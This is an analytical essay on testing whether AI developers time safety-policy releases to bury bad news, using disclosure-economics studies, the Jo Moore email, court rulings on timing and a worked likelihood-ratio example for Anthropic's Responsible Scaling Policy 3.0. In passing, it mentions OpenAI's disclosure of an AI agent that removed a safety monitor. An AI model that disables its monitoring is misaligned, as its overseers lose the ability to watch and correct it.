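A deadline can also lead a company to publish a document before it has much to put in it. By Gallagher's account, xAI's February 2025 draft consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came in August, six months late. Once a company misses a deadline, the deadline no longer explains exactly when it publishes. The August version came after Grok's antisemitic posts in July, a week before the launch of Grok Code Fast 1, and in the same month that the European Union's duties for general-purpose models began. Any of these might have prompted xAI to finish it, but the dates don't show which one did.

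Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and that deadline explains the timing. Late December, when many readers are on holiday, is also a good time to release a document that a company wants few people to notice, but companies often finish required paperwork shortly before it is due.

The deadline does not explain why Anthropic wrote a new document when it already had the Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher objects that the company ended up with two sets of rules, a detailed one that was voluntary and a vague one that was legally binding. Lawyers would have an ordinary reason to advise this, because each extra promise in the binding document is another one the state could penalize the company for breaking, at up to $1 million per violation. That advice might be prudent for Anthropic, but it would also produce the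 result Gallagher criticizes.

Laws can explain some of the content as well. METR's excerpts show that SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but says only that these "may include" several tiers. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so including such a tier in a European framework is no sign of unusual caution. Developers are responsible for how strict their rules are where the law leaves that choice to them.

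Even a firm deadline sets only the last acceptable day for publishing. A company that publishes two months early has still chosen its date, and a critic can reasonably ask why.

### Share offerings

A company preparing its first public sale of shares has legal reasons to change what it publishes and when. US securities law restricts publicity before the offering because regulators may treat it as an attempt to sell shares without giving buyers the full facts. In 2004, Google had to add a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus, the legal document describing the offering, because the interview appeared during the restricted period.

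The rules protect a private company that keeps releasing ordinary factual information to its customers, but they don't protect forecasts or other statements about the future. Policy publications consist largely of promises about future conduct, so cautious lawyers might delay one or cut it down. Investors can also sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so the company has a reason to remove any promise it may not keep before it has to describe its safety policies to investors.

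At the same time, an offering makes a good reputation more valuable, because investors may pay more for a company they expect to avoid disasters and fines. A company will therefore probably publish a burst of documents before the restrictions begin, fewer while they last, and more once they end. It could do this without any scandal to hide, although improving its reputation before selling shares is still strategic disclosure. The company also chooses the date of the offering, as it does with a launch.

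Anthropic's publication dates partly fit the idea that its share offering affected when it published. It released a run of new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that ended on 8 July 2026. It listed no more in the 134 days until its shares began trading, and it announced its training delay soon afterwards. But Anthropic had gone longer than 134 days without a new version three times before, when no offering was close, so the gap may have had nothing to do with the sale.

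### Removing the other causes

A critic can check for these causes before calling a date suspicious:

1. List the developer's launches, legal deadlines, summit promises and share offerings, and do so without looking at the publication dates. Note which kind of document each one affects. SB 53 can explain a safety framework but not a model specification.
2. If someone else set a deadline and the developer published shortly before it, stop treating the date as evidence of motive. Judge the content separately, starting with what the law or promise left the developer free to decide.
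3. If the document came out near a launch, check whether it covers the new model and whether the developer published similar documents at earlier launches. Then compare that launch with the developer's other launches, to see whether bad news was any more common when it published.
4. Compare the old and new texts. If the revision loosened a rule that the new model would otherwise have had to meet, keep the case, because the launch may be the motive. Look for an explanation from the developer that would have applied just as well with no launch coming.
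5. For a company about to sell shares, compare its publications with its own habits before it began preparing the sale, and count missing documents as well as new ones.
6. Compare only the remaining dates with the base rate. There may be too few left for any statistical test.

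## Statistical designs that test motive without inside information

A developer may publish near bad news more often than chance predicts, even after a critic excludes dates explained by launches and deadlines. It might be guarding its reputation or just correcting faults promptly. Economists with the same problem look for something that strengthens the suspected motive without creating an innocent reason to publish, then check whether publication dates change with it.

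Suppose a contract signed in 2023 lets a chief executive sell a block of shares from April 2026. She has a reason to want a high share price that April, but the company's engineers have no reason to finish a product that month. If companies with such contracts announce more good news in the months when sales are first allowed, the executives' wish to sell is a likely cause. The argument fails if the sale date is connected to the timing of good news in some other way, so researchers spend much of their effort checking for this.

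### Dates fixed by old pay contracts

Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, used contracts of this kind. Companies often pay executives in shares that vest on a set date and cannot be sold before then. John Eyler of the retailer Toys "R" Us, for example, received 20,000 shares on 1 April 2004, half of which vested two years later and the rest a year after that. Vesting periods in the study averaged more than three years, and a board can hardly predict that far ahead which month will bring good news.

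The researchers compared vesting dates with 337,547 news items that companies released from 2002 onwards. A chief executive was 11 percentage points more likely to sell shares in a month when some of them vested. In months when the researchers expected a sale because shares were vesting, companies released 0.57 more items whose timing managers could choose, such as product announcements. That was 20% above the average of 2.79.

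The extra news items in vesting months were positive, and companies released fewer items in the months just before and after, which suggests that managers had moved news from one month to another. Earnings announcements and shareholder meetings, which are harder to move, were no more frequent than usual. If companies had just been busier in vesting months, they would probably have released more news of every kind.

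The 20% figure applies to months in which vesting leads to a sale. Across all vesting months, the same estimates imply about 0.06 extra items per month, or one every 16 vesting months. The study is good evidence that some chief executives time their announcements, but it gives little reason to suspect any particular announcement.

Aboody and Kasznik (2000) studied a case in which executives want a low share price. A stock option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the award. Stanford Graduate School of Business (1999) reported that each dollar off that price was worth $44,200 to a chief executive with an average award of 65,000 options. Executives therefore gain if bad news comes out before the award and good news after it.

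Executives might also gain by changing the date of an option award, so Aboody and Kasznik used only companies that made awards on a fixed schedule. Their sample contained 2,039 awards by 572 companies between 1992 and 1996. Share prices and analysts' forecasts moved as the theory predicted. The direct evidence about disclosure came from only 70 earnings forecasts. As Edmans and colleagues summarize it, executives who received options just before an earnings announcement were more likely to issue pessimistic forecasts than those who received them afterwards.

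These two studies support each other because the executives had opposite motives in them. A seasonal rise in good news might explain the vesting result, but it would not explain bad news before option awards. *Voluntary Disclosures and the Exercise of CEO Stock Options* found a similar reversal. Good news was more common before chief executives exercised their options and sold the shares, and bad news was more common when they kept the shares. That evidence is weaker, though, because executives choose when to exercise their options and may have been responding to the news.

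A pay-based test would not yet work for AI developers. A new safety framework is unlikely to move the share price of Microsoft or Google, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks by early December 2026.

### Events that planners can and cannot foresee

A government that wants to avoid attention can act when other stories will dominate the news, but only if it knows when that will be. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, tested this idea on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict from 2000 to 2011. They expected Israel to want less American coverage of attacks that might kill civilians. To measure competing news, they added up the time US television networks gave each evening to their top three stories unrelated to the conflict.

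A crisis elsewhere in the Middle East could affect both American headlines and Israeli strategy, so the researchers also listed events that were unrelated to the conflict and had dates known in advance, mainly US elections and the football World Cup. They left out party conventions and State of the Union addresses because politicians often discussed the conflict there. The list covered 159 days. Israeli forces carried out deadly attacks on 38.7% of other days, and the figure was 14.5 percentage points higher on the listed days.

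Disasters in the United States also crowded other stories out of the news, but Israeli attacks were no more frequent around them. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the study because a planner can foresee elections but not disasters. If attacks had increased around both, planning could not have been the reason, and a hidden link between American news and the fighting would have been more likely.

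Other comparisons fit deliberate timing. Israel's targeted killings of individual militants, which are hard to postpone, showed no clear relationship with the news. Neither did attacks with light weapons, which were less likely to kill civilians. Attacks were related to the news in densely populated areas but not elsewhere, though chance could explain that difference. Palestinian attacks showed no pattern, but the researchers had made no firm prediction about them because publicity could help or harm militant groups.

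Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, applied the method to 1,647 executive orders from 1979 to 2016. US presidents can issue these orders without a vote in Congress. When the opposing party controlled at least one chamber of Congress, presidents signed an order on about 10% of days. That probability rose by 2.3 percentage points when the next day's top stories ran five minutes longer. Presidents whose own party controlled Congress showed no such pattern, probably because they expected less criticism.

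The researchers then used the wording of news stories to separate expected events, such as election campaigns and sports, from surprises, such as accidents and violent crimes. Presidents were more likely to sign orders before expected news, but not before surprises. The study found no effect for routine orders. It also found none for orders that dealt with emergencies or that television had covered in advance, but these were only about 5% and 6% of the total, so it could easily have missed an effect.

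In both studies, the timing of the executive orders or Israeli attacks was more closely related to the next day's news than to the same day's. Reports on the day of an executive order tended to give the president's account, while reports a day later more often included reactions from Congress. The day after an Israeli attack, reports were more likely to show funerals and interviews with victims' relatives. A researcher who checked only same-day news for distractions would have missed most of the pattern.

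Mixing expected news with surprises makes deliberate timing harder to detect, because nobody can plan around a surprise. Durante and Zhuravskaya's estimates were five to six times larger when they used only the variation in news that came from scheduled events.

Djourelova and Durante could not rule out that presidents had created some of the distractions themselves, because the pattern also appeared in expected stories that mentioned the president. AI developers can also create distractions, by launching a product. A test of their timing should therefore count only distractions that outsiders schedule.

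### Tests for AI developers

If developers publish pre-emptively, they should publish more in the week before a scheduled hearing than in the week before a surprise lawsuit. The lawsuits provide the base rate, because an unforeseen event cannot have caused an earlier publication. If publications are equally common before both, the cause may be something else, such as product launches that attract both hearings and lawsuits. Researchers would need to exclude any lawsuit the developer had been warned about.

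This test needs far more cases than exist. Suppose a developer publishes six policy documents a year, so about 11% of weeks contain one, and doubles this rate in the week before a hearing. A researcher would need roughly 180 hearings and 180 lawsuits to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No AI developer is likely to have faced that many hearings. Lawsuits are more numerous but come in batches, so the 13 complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026 would count as little more than one event.

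The study of executive orders suggests comparing unwelcome changes with welcome ones. If a developer buries changes that weaken its rules, those changes should tend to come out just before elections and other scheduled events that dominate the news, while changes that strengthen the rules should show no such pattern. Someone who doesn't know the dates should classify each change as weakening or strengthening the rules.

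The test could produce a striking result even with only a handful of clearly unwelcome revisions. The scheduled events in Durante and Zhuravskaya's study covered about 4% of days. At that rate, if a developer had made three unwelcome revisions, the probability of at least two falling on such days by chance would be about 1 in 200. Finding no matches would mean little, because a developer can also hide a change by not announcing it.

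A developer's rivals can provide another comparison, much as companies outside the oil industry do in research on oil spills. If only the developer in the scandal publishes afterward, a shared cause such as a summit is unlikely. METR's list of twelve companies provides eleven rivals. Suppose exactly one of the twelve publishes in the week after a scandal. If all were equally likely to publish, the chance that it was the company in the scandal would be 1 in 12, or 8%, so one scandal could not produce a significant result at the usual 5% level. The chance of the same outcome after two separate scandals would be 1 in 144.

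OpenAI and Anthropic publish more often than most other developers, and the researcher would have to allow for that. Rivals may also publish because of the scandal, as other oil companies did after the Exxon Valdez spill. The comparison would then understate the scandal's effect.

The researcher could instead compare the timing of a developer's update with that of its past updates, but the gaps between versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Model Spec vary so much that an early or late update may not be unusual.

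How a developer announces its updates may reveal more than when it publishes them. OpenAI's release notes for the October and December 2025 versions of the Model Spec, which added protections for distressed and teenage users, directed readers to blog posts about the changes. The notes for the September 2025 version, which mostly concerned agents and the ranking of instructions, did not. OpenAI may have been drawing attention to changes that improved its image, or it may have thought that parents would care more about teenagers' safety than about the ranking of instructions. If OpenAI announced changes that weakened its rules less prominently than equally important changes that strengthened them, that would be better evidence that it was burying unfavorable changes than an unusual publication date would be.

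### Comparing the text of successive versions

A researcher can also test whether a revision deals with the controversy that supposedly prompted it:

1. List the controversies, their dates and their subjects before reading the revisions.
2. Compare each version with the previous one line by line, and collect every passage that the developer added, deleted or reworded.
3. Ask people who don't know the dates to label the subject of each passage.
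4. Check whether edits on the subject of a controversy become more common after it begins. Compare them with edits to earlier versions and edits on subjects that nobody was complaining about.

The Model Spec versions that followed the Raine family's lawsuit show how this might work. The table uses OpenAI's summaries of the changes, but a full test would need the complete texts. For the latest version, the table uses Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a page that collects and summarizes the company's notes.

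| Version | Days after the lawsuit | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | 17 | Ranking of instructions; limits on what agents may do |
| 27 October 2025 | 62 | Delusions and mania; emotional reliance on the model; instructions from software tools |
| 18 December 2025 | 114 | New section on users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | 357 | Relationships between the model and teenagers; false premises; the model's abilities and limits |
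| 29 October 2026 | 429 | Five core values; human intent; oversight; memory; personalization |

The October and December 2025 versions covered emotional distress and teenage users, the subjects of the lawsuit and the Senate hearing. Many documents could be published near the time of a lawsuit by chance, but few would also happen to add rules on the same subjects. This overlap makes it more likely that the criticism, or the harm behind it, led OpenAI to write these passages.

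New products are another possible cause. OpenAI says they often lead to changes in the Model Spec, and gives rules for users under 18 as an example. The company was building a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which would have needed such rules even if nobody had sued. But the lawsuit may have influenced that product too.

A match in content can also mislead. The October 2026 version included guidance on oversight, which seems to fit OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier about the agent that removed a safety monitor. But OpenAI may have started writing that guidance before the incident.

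Even a perfect match could not separate reform from image repair. A company would add guidance on delusions if it had learned that its rules were failing distressed users, but also if its lawyers wanted to show a court that it had acted. Both motives may be present. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) listed preventing serious harm to users among its goals, along with protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm".

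Changes to the models themselves are better evidence of reform. OpenAI reported that it updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to recognize distress better, 24 days before it published the expanded rules. If it had only wanted a better document, it would not have needed to change the model. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios for checking how well models follow the document. Outsiders could use similar tests to see whether behavior changed along with the text. But a company also has a selfish reason to make its models safer, since that lowers the risk of further lawsuits.

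### Available records

OpenAI provides the best public material for comparing texts. Its GitHub repository contains every released version of the Model Spec since 12 February 2025, so a researcher would need to find only the original May 2024 version elsewhere.

Line-by-line comparison works poorly when a developer reorganizes a document. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, notes that the whole structure had changed and mostly assesses the text afresh. Software that compares lines would mark much of such a document as new even where the rules had not changed. The researcher would need to match passages by subject, and probably do so again for the October 2026 version, which OpenAI reorganized around five values.

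Anthropic's changelog dates each version of its policies and summarizes what changed. A researcher could account for launches using OpenAI's *Changelog*, which lists new models and features by date. But developers write these records themselves, and a date on a page doesn't prove when the public could first read it. Releasebot first recorded OpenAI's note about the 29 October update on 6 November, either because Releasebot was slow or because OpenAI posted the note late. News coverage confirms the date of the 29 October version, but a minor update might get no coverage.

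Independent archives can help detect unannounced policy changes. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since 11 November 2025, which should reveal most such changes within hours. The archive focuses on the rules for using these services, so a study of safety frameworks would need its own similar monitoring.

A researcher could start by collecting unwelcome changes from Watchtower, a dashboard run by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group. According to Gallagher, it tracks policy changes and violations at the major AI companies. Because critics compiled it, the researcher would need to add welcome changes and have someone neutral classify all the changes. Watchtower does not test whether companies timed the changes strategically, and no published study appears to have applied any of these designs to AI developers.

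The text comparison is the most practical place to start, because one revision can contain dozens of edited passages. But passages in the same revision are not independent evidence, and the eight known versions of the Model Spec allow only seven comparisons between successive versions. Seven are enough to study how OpenAI responded to a few controversies, but too few to estimate how often AI developers revise their rules because of criticism.

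## Documents and testimony that show why a date was chosen

Statistical tests need many dates, but most accusations concern only one. To judge a single date, an outsider needs evidence of what the people who chose it were thinking, and occasionally one of them has written down the reason.

### The Jo Moore email

On 11 September 2001, after hijacked planes had hit the World Trade Center, Jo Moore emailed two colleagues at the British government's department for transport and local government. Moore was a special adviser, a political appointee working for the minister in charge, Stephen Byers. According to *Ministerial Conduct DTLR*, Hansard's official record of a parliamentary debate on the affair, she wrote at 2:55 p.m. that it was "now a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". She suggested councillors' expenses. The next day, the department published consultation documents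 on allowances for local councillors.

Without the email, the date would have been almost worthless as evidence, because government departments publish something on most working days and many announcements on 12 September must have had nothing to do with the attacks. The email showed that someone with influence over publicity had seen the attacks as an opportunity and had a particular announcement in mind.

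It did not show that she changed the date. Byers told Parliament that the department had provisionally chosen 12 September at the end of the previous week, and that the local government minister had cleared the press notice on 10 September. If he was right, the documents would have come out on 12 September even if Moore had never written. Theresa May, for the opposition, asked why Moore had then picked that announcement to bury. Byers replied that it was presumably advice, and that nobody had acted on it. Moore may not have known about the plan. Either way, a person can have a motive for choosing a date without that motive affecting which date is chosen.

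May also accused the department of rushing out unpopular planning guidance for south-west England on 12 September. Byers answered this in more detail, saying that he had agreed the text in early August for publication on 5 September, and that before the end of August the department had postponed it by a week because of printing delays. By his account, copies arrived on 10 September and staff posted them to interested parties on the morning of the 11th, before the first plane hit at 1:45 p.m. British time. The printers and recipients could have contradicted him, so his answer is much stronger than a general denial.

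Another MP asked whether the opposition would have kept quiet if the government had delayed its bad news by a month. The opposition would probably have objected to any date.

However, Byers was defending himself, and the public had only his description of the records. He said in a written answer that the department had considered a range of dates before settling on 12 September (Hansard, 2001). When May asked him to publish the emails and other correspondence behind the announcements, he replied that disclosing such material was not the practice (Hansard, 2 November 2001).

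Moore's email became public only because someone read it aloud at an event some weeks later and a guest leaked it to the media, as Stanley recounts in *Jo Moore and Martin Sixsmith*. Most such messages probably stay private, so the lack of a known email about an AI developer's publication date is weak evidence that the developer did not choose the date strategically.

### What executives say when asked

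Researchers can also ask managers directly. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, and 53% said they favored neither good nor bad news in how quickly they released it. In interviews, some executives said that companies delay bad news, hoping that matters will improve before they have to report it. In Chen and Mohan's *Timing the Disclosure of Information* (1994), over a third of managers said they would move the date of an earnings announcement because of the news.

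These results are compatible. A manager could generally report good and bad news equally fast and still move an awkward announcement from Thursday to Friday. If 53% of executives have no preference, up to 47% may have one, though some of those will release bad news faster to avoid lawsuits.

Managers have a reason to deny that they would move a disclosure date because of the news, even in an anonymous survey, and few would falsely admit to it. Dishonest answers are therefore more likely to make a survey understate the practice than overstate it. Executives do admit to some unflattering behavior, though. About 80% of those in Graham and colleagues' survey said they would cut spending on things like research and advertising to meet an earnings target.

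Other errors could push the figure up. A manager who says she would move a date may never have done so, and managers who care about timing may be more willing to answer questions about it. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. A manager may believe she published on Thursday because the text was ready, although she would have found something else to fix if Thursday had been a bad day for the company.

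Surveys are therefore useful for estimating how common the practice is, but they cannot identify who did it. It would also be hard to promise anonymity in a survey of AI developers, because so few companies publish safety frameworks and so few people at each help choose the date.

### Records that could settle an AI case

The table ranks the records that would be most useful for judging why an AI developer chose a date. In an embargoed briefing, journalists see a document early and agree not to report on it before a set time.

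| Rank | Record | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Messages about the release date | The reasons of the people who chose it | A message may give only one person's view |
| 2 | Drafts and approval logs | When staff finished the text and when managers approved the date | They rarely give reasons |
| 3 | Embargoed briefings | That the company had set the date by a certain time | The company can change the date later |
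| 4 | Press plans | Which events the company expected, and how it meant to respond | A careful plan lists such events even if they had no influence |
| 5 | Sworn testimony | What the written records leave out | Memory and self-interest |

Messages come first because people may give their reasons in them, and usually write them before anyone has accused the company of anything. But their value as evidence depends on the sender's authority. Moore could advise officials, but Stanley explains that special advisers like Moore could not give orders to press officers. Similarly, a message from a junior publicist at an AI developer would be weak evidence of why the chief executive approved a date, unless the chief executive replied to it.

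Drafts and logs can sometimes resolve a case even when no message gives the reason for the date. If managers approved a date three weeks before a lawsuit they could not have foreseen, they did not choose it because of the lawsuit. Emails about embargoed briefings are useful evidence because journalists hold their own copies, which the company cannot alter.

Witnesses testify under penalty of perjury, and the other side's lawyers can question them. But they often testify years later, after preparing with their lawyers and learning what the accusation is. Even honest witnesses can get the order of events wrong. A recipient of Moore's email wrote in The Independent that it arrived at 2:55 p.m., less than an hour after the second tower collapsed. But May told Parliament that both towers fell between 3:00 and 3:30 p.m. The recipient probably meant that the second tower had been hit by then. His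 mistake is harmless, but a similar mistake in testimony about an AI developer could reverse the apparent order of a scandal and a decision to publish.

A company that releases its own records can choose the favorable ones. Lawsuits are a better source because a court can order each side to hand over relevant documents, including embarrassing ones. On 30 June 2026, emails between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, became public in one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Department of Defense. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes their argument over limits on the military's use of Claude. Litigation in 2026 also unsealed messages and testimony from OpenAI on other subjects.

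Nobody has to explain a publication date in court unless the date bears on some other claim. It may in the Raine family's suit against OpenAI, because the family's lawyers cite the timing of the company's August 2025 post about its safeguards as evidence of its state of mind. The lawyers would therefore have a reason to request messages about when to publish the post.

Some records should exist even without a scandal. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose any changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If Anthropic followed this procedure for version 3.0 itself, its board papers should show when the directors approved the text and perhaps when it was due to take effect.

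Anthropic's public records are less useful for this purpose. The company posts marked-up comparisons of several versions, which show what changed but not when anyone wrote the changes or chose the publication date.

### How courts treat timing

US courts often have to decide whether one event caused another that closely followed it. Workers who complain of discrimination, for example, may suspect that a later transfer or dismissal is a punishment. *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) brought such a dispute to the Supreme Court. Shirley Breeden sued her employer on 1 April 1997. On 10 April, a supervisor told a union official that she was thinking of transferring Breeden, and the transfer went ahead the following month.

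Despite the suspicious timing, there was no sign that the supervisor knew about the lawsuit before the school district received it on 11 April. The court held that an employer does not have to suspend a planned transfer when it learns of a lawsuit. Going ahead with a transfer it was already considering, even if it had not made a final decision, is no evidence that the lawsuit caused the transfer.

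Breeden had also filed a complaint with a government agency about 20 months before the transfer. The court said that a gap that long did not by itself suggest any causal link. A worker who relies on timing alone as initial evidence of causation must show that the employer acted very soon after learning of the complaint. The court cited earlier decisions that had found three or four months too long.

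A critic of an AI developer can use two of these ideas. The gap between an event and a publication should start when the people who chose the publication date learned of the event, which may be before or after the public did. And if the company was already preparing the document when the event happened, publishing it afterward is poor evidence that the event was the cause.

The second idea is less helpful when the accusation concerns only the choice of day. Breeden complained about being transferred at all, and the day of the transfer would have made little difference to her.

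In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a worker claiming retaliation must ultimately prove that the employer would not have acted as it did without the complaint. Applied to a publication date, this standard would require proof that the document would have come out on another day without the alleged motive. If Byers described the planning correctly, the accusation about councillors' allowances would fail this test, even with Moore's email as evidence.

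Courts can still reach firm conclusions about motive. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that a federal judge called the government's treatment of Anthropic retaliation in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. That ruling was about the government's motives, so it is not evidence of why Anthropic chose any of its own dates.

Investors who sue a company for securities fraud must show that it misled them deliberately or, in most courts, recklessly. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that such a lawsuit can go ahead only if a judge, considering the allegations together, finds the guilty explanation at least as convincing as any innocent one.

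A motive such as personal financial gain can strengthen the investors' case, but they can succeed without one. A general wish to do well is usually not a specific enough motive. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), a federal appeals court said investors could not rely on motives that most company executives share, such as wanting the company to appear profitable. Investors have a better argument when executives sell an unusual number of shares just before bad news.

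The same reasoning applies to AI developers. A developer always wants a better reputation, so that wish cannot explain why it published on one day rather than another. A critic needs a motive that was stronger on the chosen day, for example because of a hearing that afternoon.

### Combining the evidence on version 3.0

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the charge is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the charge, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. To combine several pieces of evidence, a critic starts with the odds that the charge is true before seeing any of them and multiplies those odds by each ratio.

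One charge is that Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 because of the Pentagon's ultimatum that day. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that a developer has timed a release to suit the news are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. This is lower than the share of managers in Chen and Mohan's survey who would move a date, because a manager who is willing to move a date will not always do so.

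| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the charge is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The policy and the ultimatum coincided | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| A record shows that Anthropic had fixed the date before the ultimatum | 0.1 | 1 to 20 | 5% |

The coincidence gets a modest ratio because publications often fall near bad news by chance. With 24 adverse events a year and an eight-day window, the base rate is 41%. The ratio therefore could not exceed 2.4, even if a developer that timed its releases always published within the window. A ratio of 2 means that such a developer would publish within the window 82% of the time.

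A critic might reply that a same-day match with an event as big as the ultimatum is much rarer than that and use a ratio of 10, which is fair only if the critic had decided in advance how big an event must be to count. With that ratio, the odds would rise to 5 to 2, or 71%, and the record would then bring them back down to 1 to 4.

The ratio for the record is 0.1 instead of zero because Anthropic could have set a provisional date and then kept it partly because the ultimatum made it convenient. Anthropic could also have anticipated the ultimatum, since Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had reported the threat by 15 February. The age of the record therefore matters. A December board minute naming 24 February would be very hard to reconcile with the charge. An email from 20 February would predate the ultimatum but not the public dispute. If that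 email had a ratio of 0.5, it would lower the odds only from 1:2 to 1:4.

The record could also support the charge. Suppose a senior executive had written a message proposing to release the policy that day because reporters would be busy with the Pentagon. If such a message were 50 times as likely if the charge were true as if it were false, the odds of the charge being true would rise from 1:2 to 25:1, a probability of about 96%.

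Much of the evidence in the public argument, including Anthropic's denial, is about equally likely whether or not the date was chosen strategically (a likelihood ratio close to 1). News reports can also make the case look stronger than it is. Engadget and Gizmodo both pointed out the coincidence, but they were describing the same two events, so a critic should count the coincidence only once.

### How Anthropic prepared version 3.0

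Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's development, gave the most detailed account of its preparation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post published on the day of the release. He wrote that he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main focus. He first pushed for the new version that February, a year before its release, and called the process "very long and effortful". He also received private feedback on previews of the policy and its accompanying documents.

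Karnofsky was defending his own work and was not under oath. But his colleagues and the people who read the previews would know if he had invented a year of preparation. Williams and Freund also say he led the project. So it is very unlikely that Anthropic wrote the policy in response to the ultimatum.

Karnofsky also explained why Anthropic did not wait longer. He thought the old policy was distorting the company's safety work every day, because declaring that a model had crossed the next danger threshold could have forced a costly pause. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky argued that abandoning the commitment at the last possible moment would send a worse signal to other developers than revising it earlier. He considered the change urgent and wished it had come much sooner.

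These are reasons to publish in early 2026 instead of 2027. They apply equally to 17 February or 3 March, and Karnofsky gave no reason for choosing 24 February.

Karnofsky wrote that the policy should ideally require outside review of Anthropic's risk reports at a somewhat lower level of model capability than it does. He attributed the higher threshold partly to "time constraints" and said a later version, perhaps 3.1, might refine it. This suggests that the team was short of time, possibly because it was working towards a fixed date, which would be evidence against a last-minute decision. But people also run short of time without a deadline, especially if they think a change is overdue.

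Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave *TIME* an interview about the policy before its release. Duffy and Eadicicco quoted him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. An advance interview usually comes with an agreement about when the magazine can publish. If *TIME* had agreed to a publication date of 24 February before the ultimatum, its emails would be the kind of record that has a ratio of 0.1 in the example, and Anthropic could not have altered the magazine's copies. The interview alone is weaker evidence, because it could have taken place weeks before the release or only the day before.

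A year of drafting is almost no evidence of why Anthropic picked 24 February, because that much drafting is about equally likely whether the company chose the day for its news value or because the board had finished its review.

The amount of material makes a decision within a few hours less plausible. Besides the policy, Risk Report and Roadmap, Anthropic had to coordinate an announcement and the *TIME* interview, and Karnofsky answered more than a dozen anticipated questions in his post. Anthropic could more easily have postponed all this because of the ultimatum than brought it forward. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) dates the ultimatum to 24 February, which would have left Anthropic less than a day to react.

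Anthropic could more easily have chosen the date in the preceding week or two, when the dispute was already public, or considered a delay on the day of the release and decided against it. Karnofsky's account fits both possibilities, and also a date the company had set in January for unrelated reasons. The board's papers, the company's messages about the release and *TIME*'s correspondence could show which happened.
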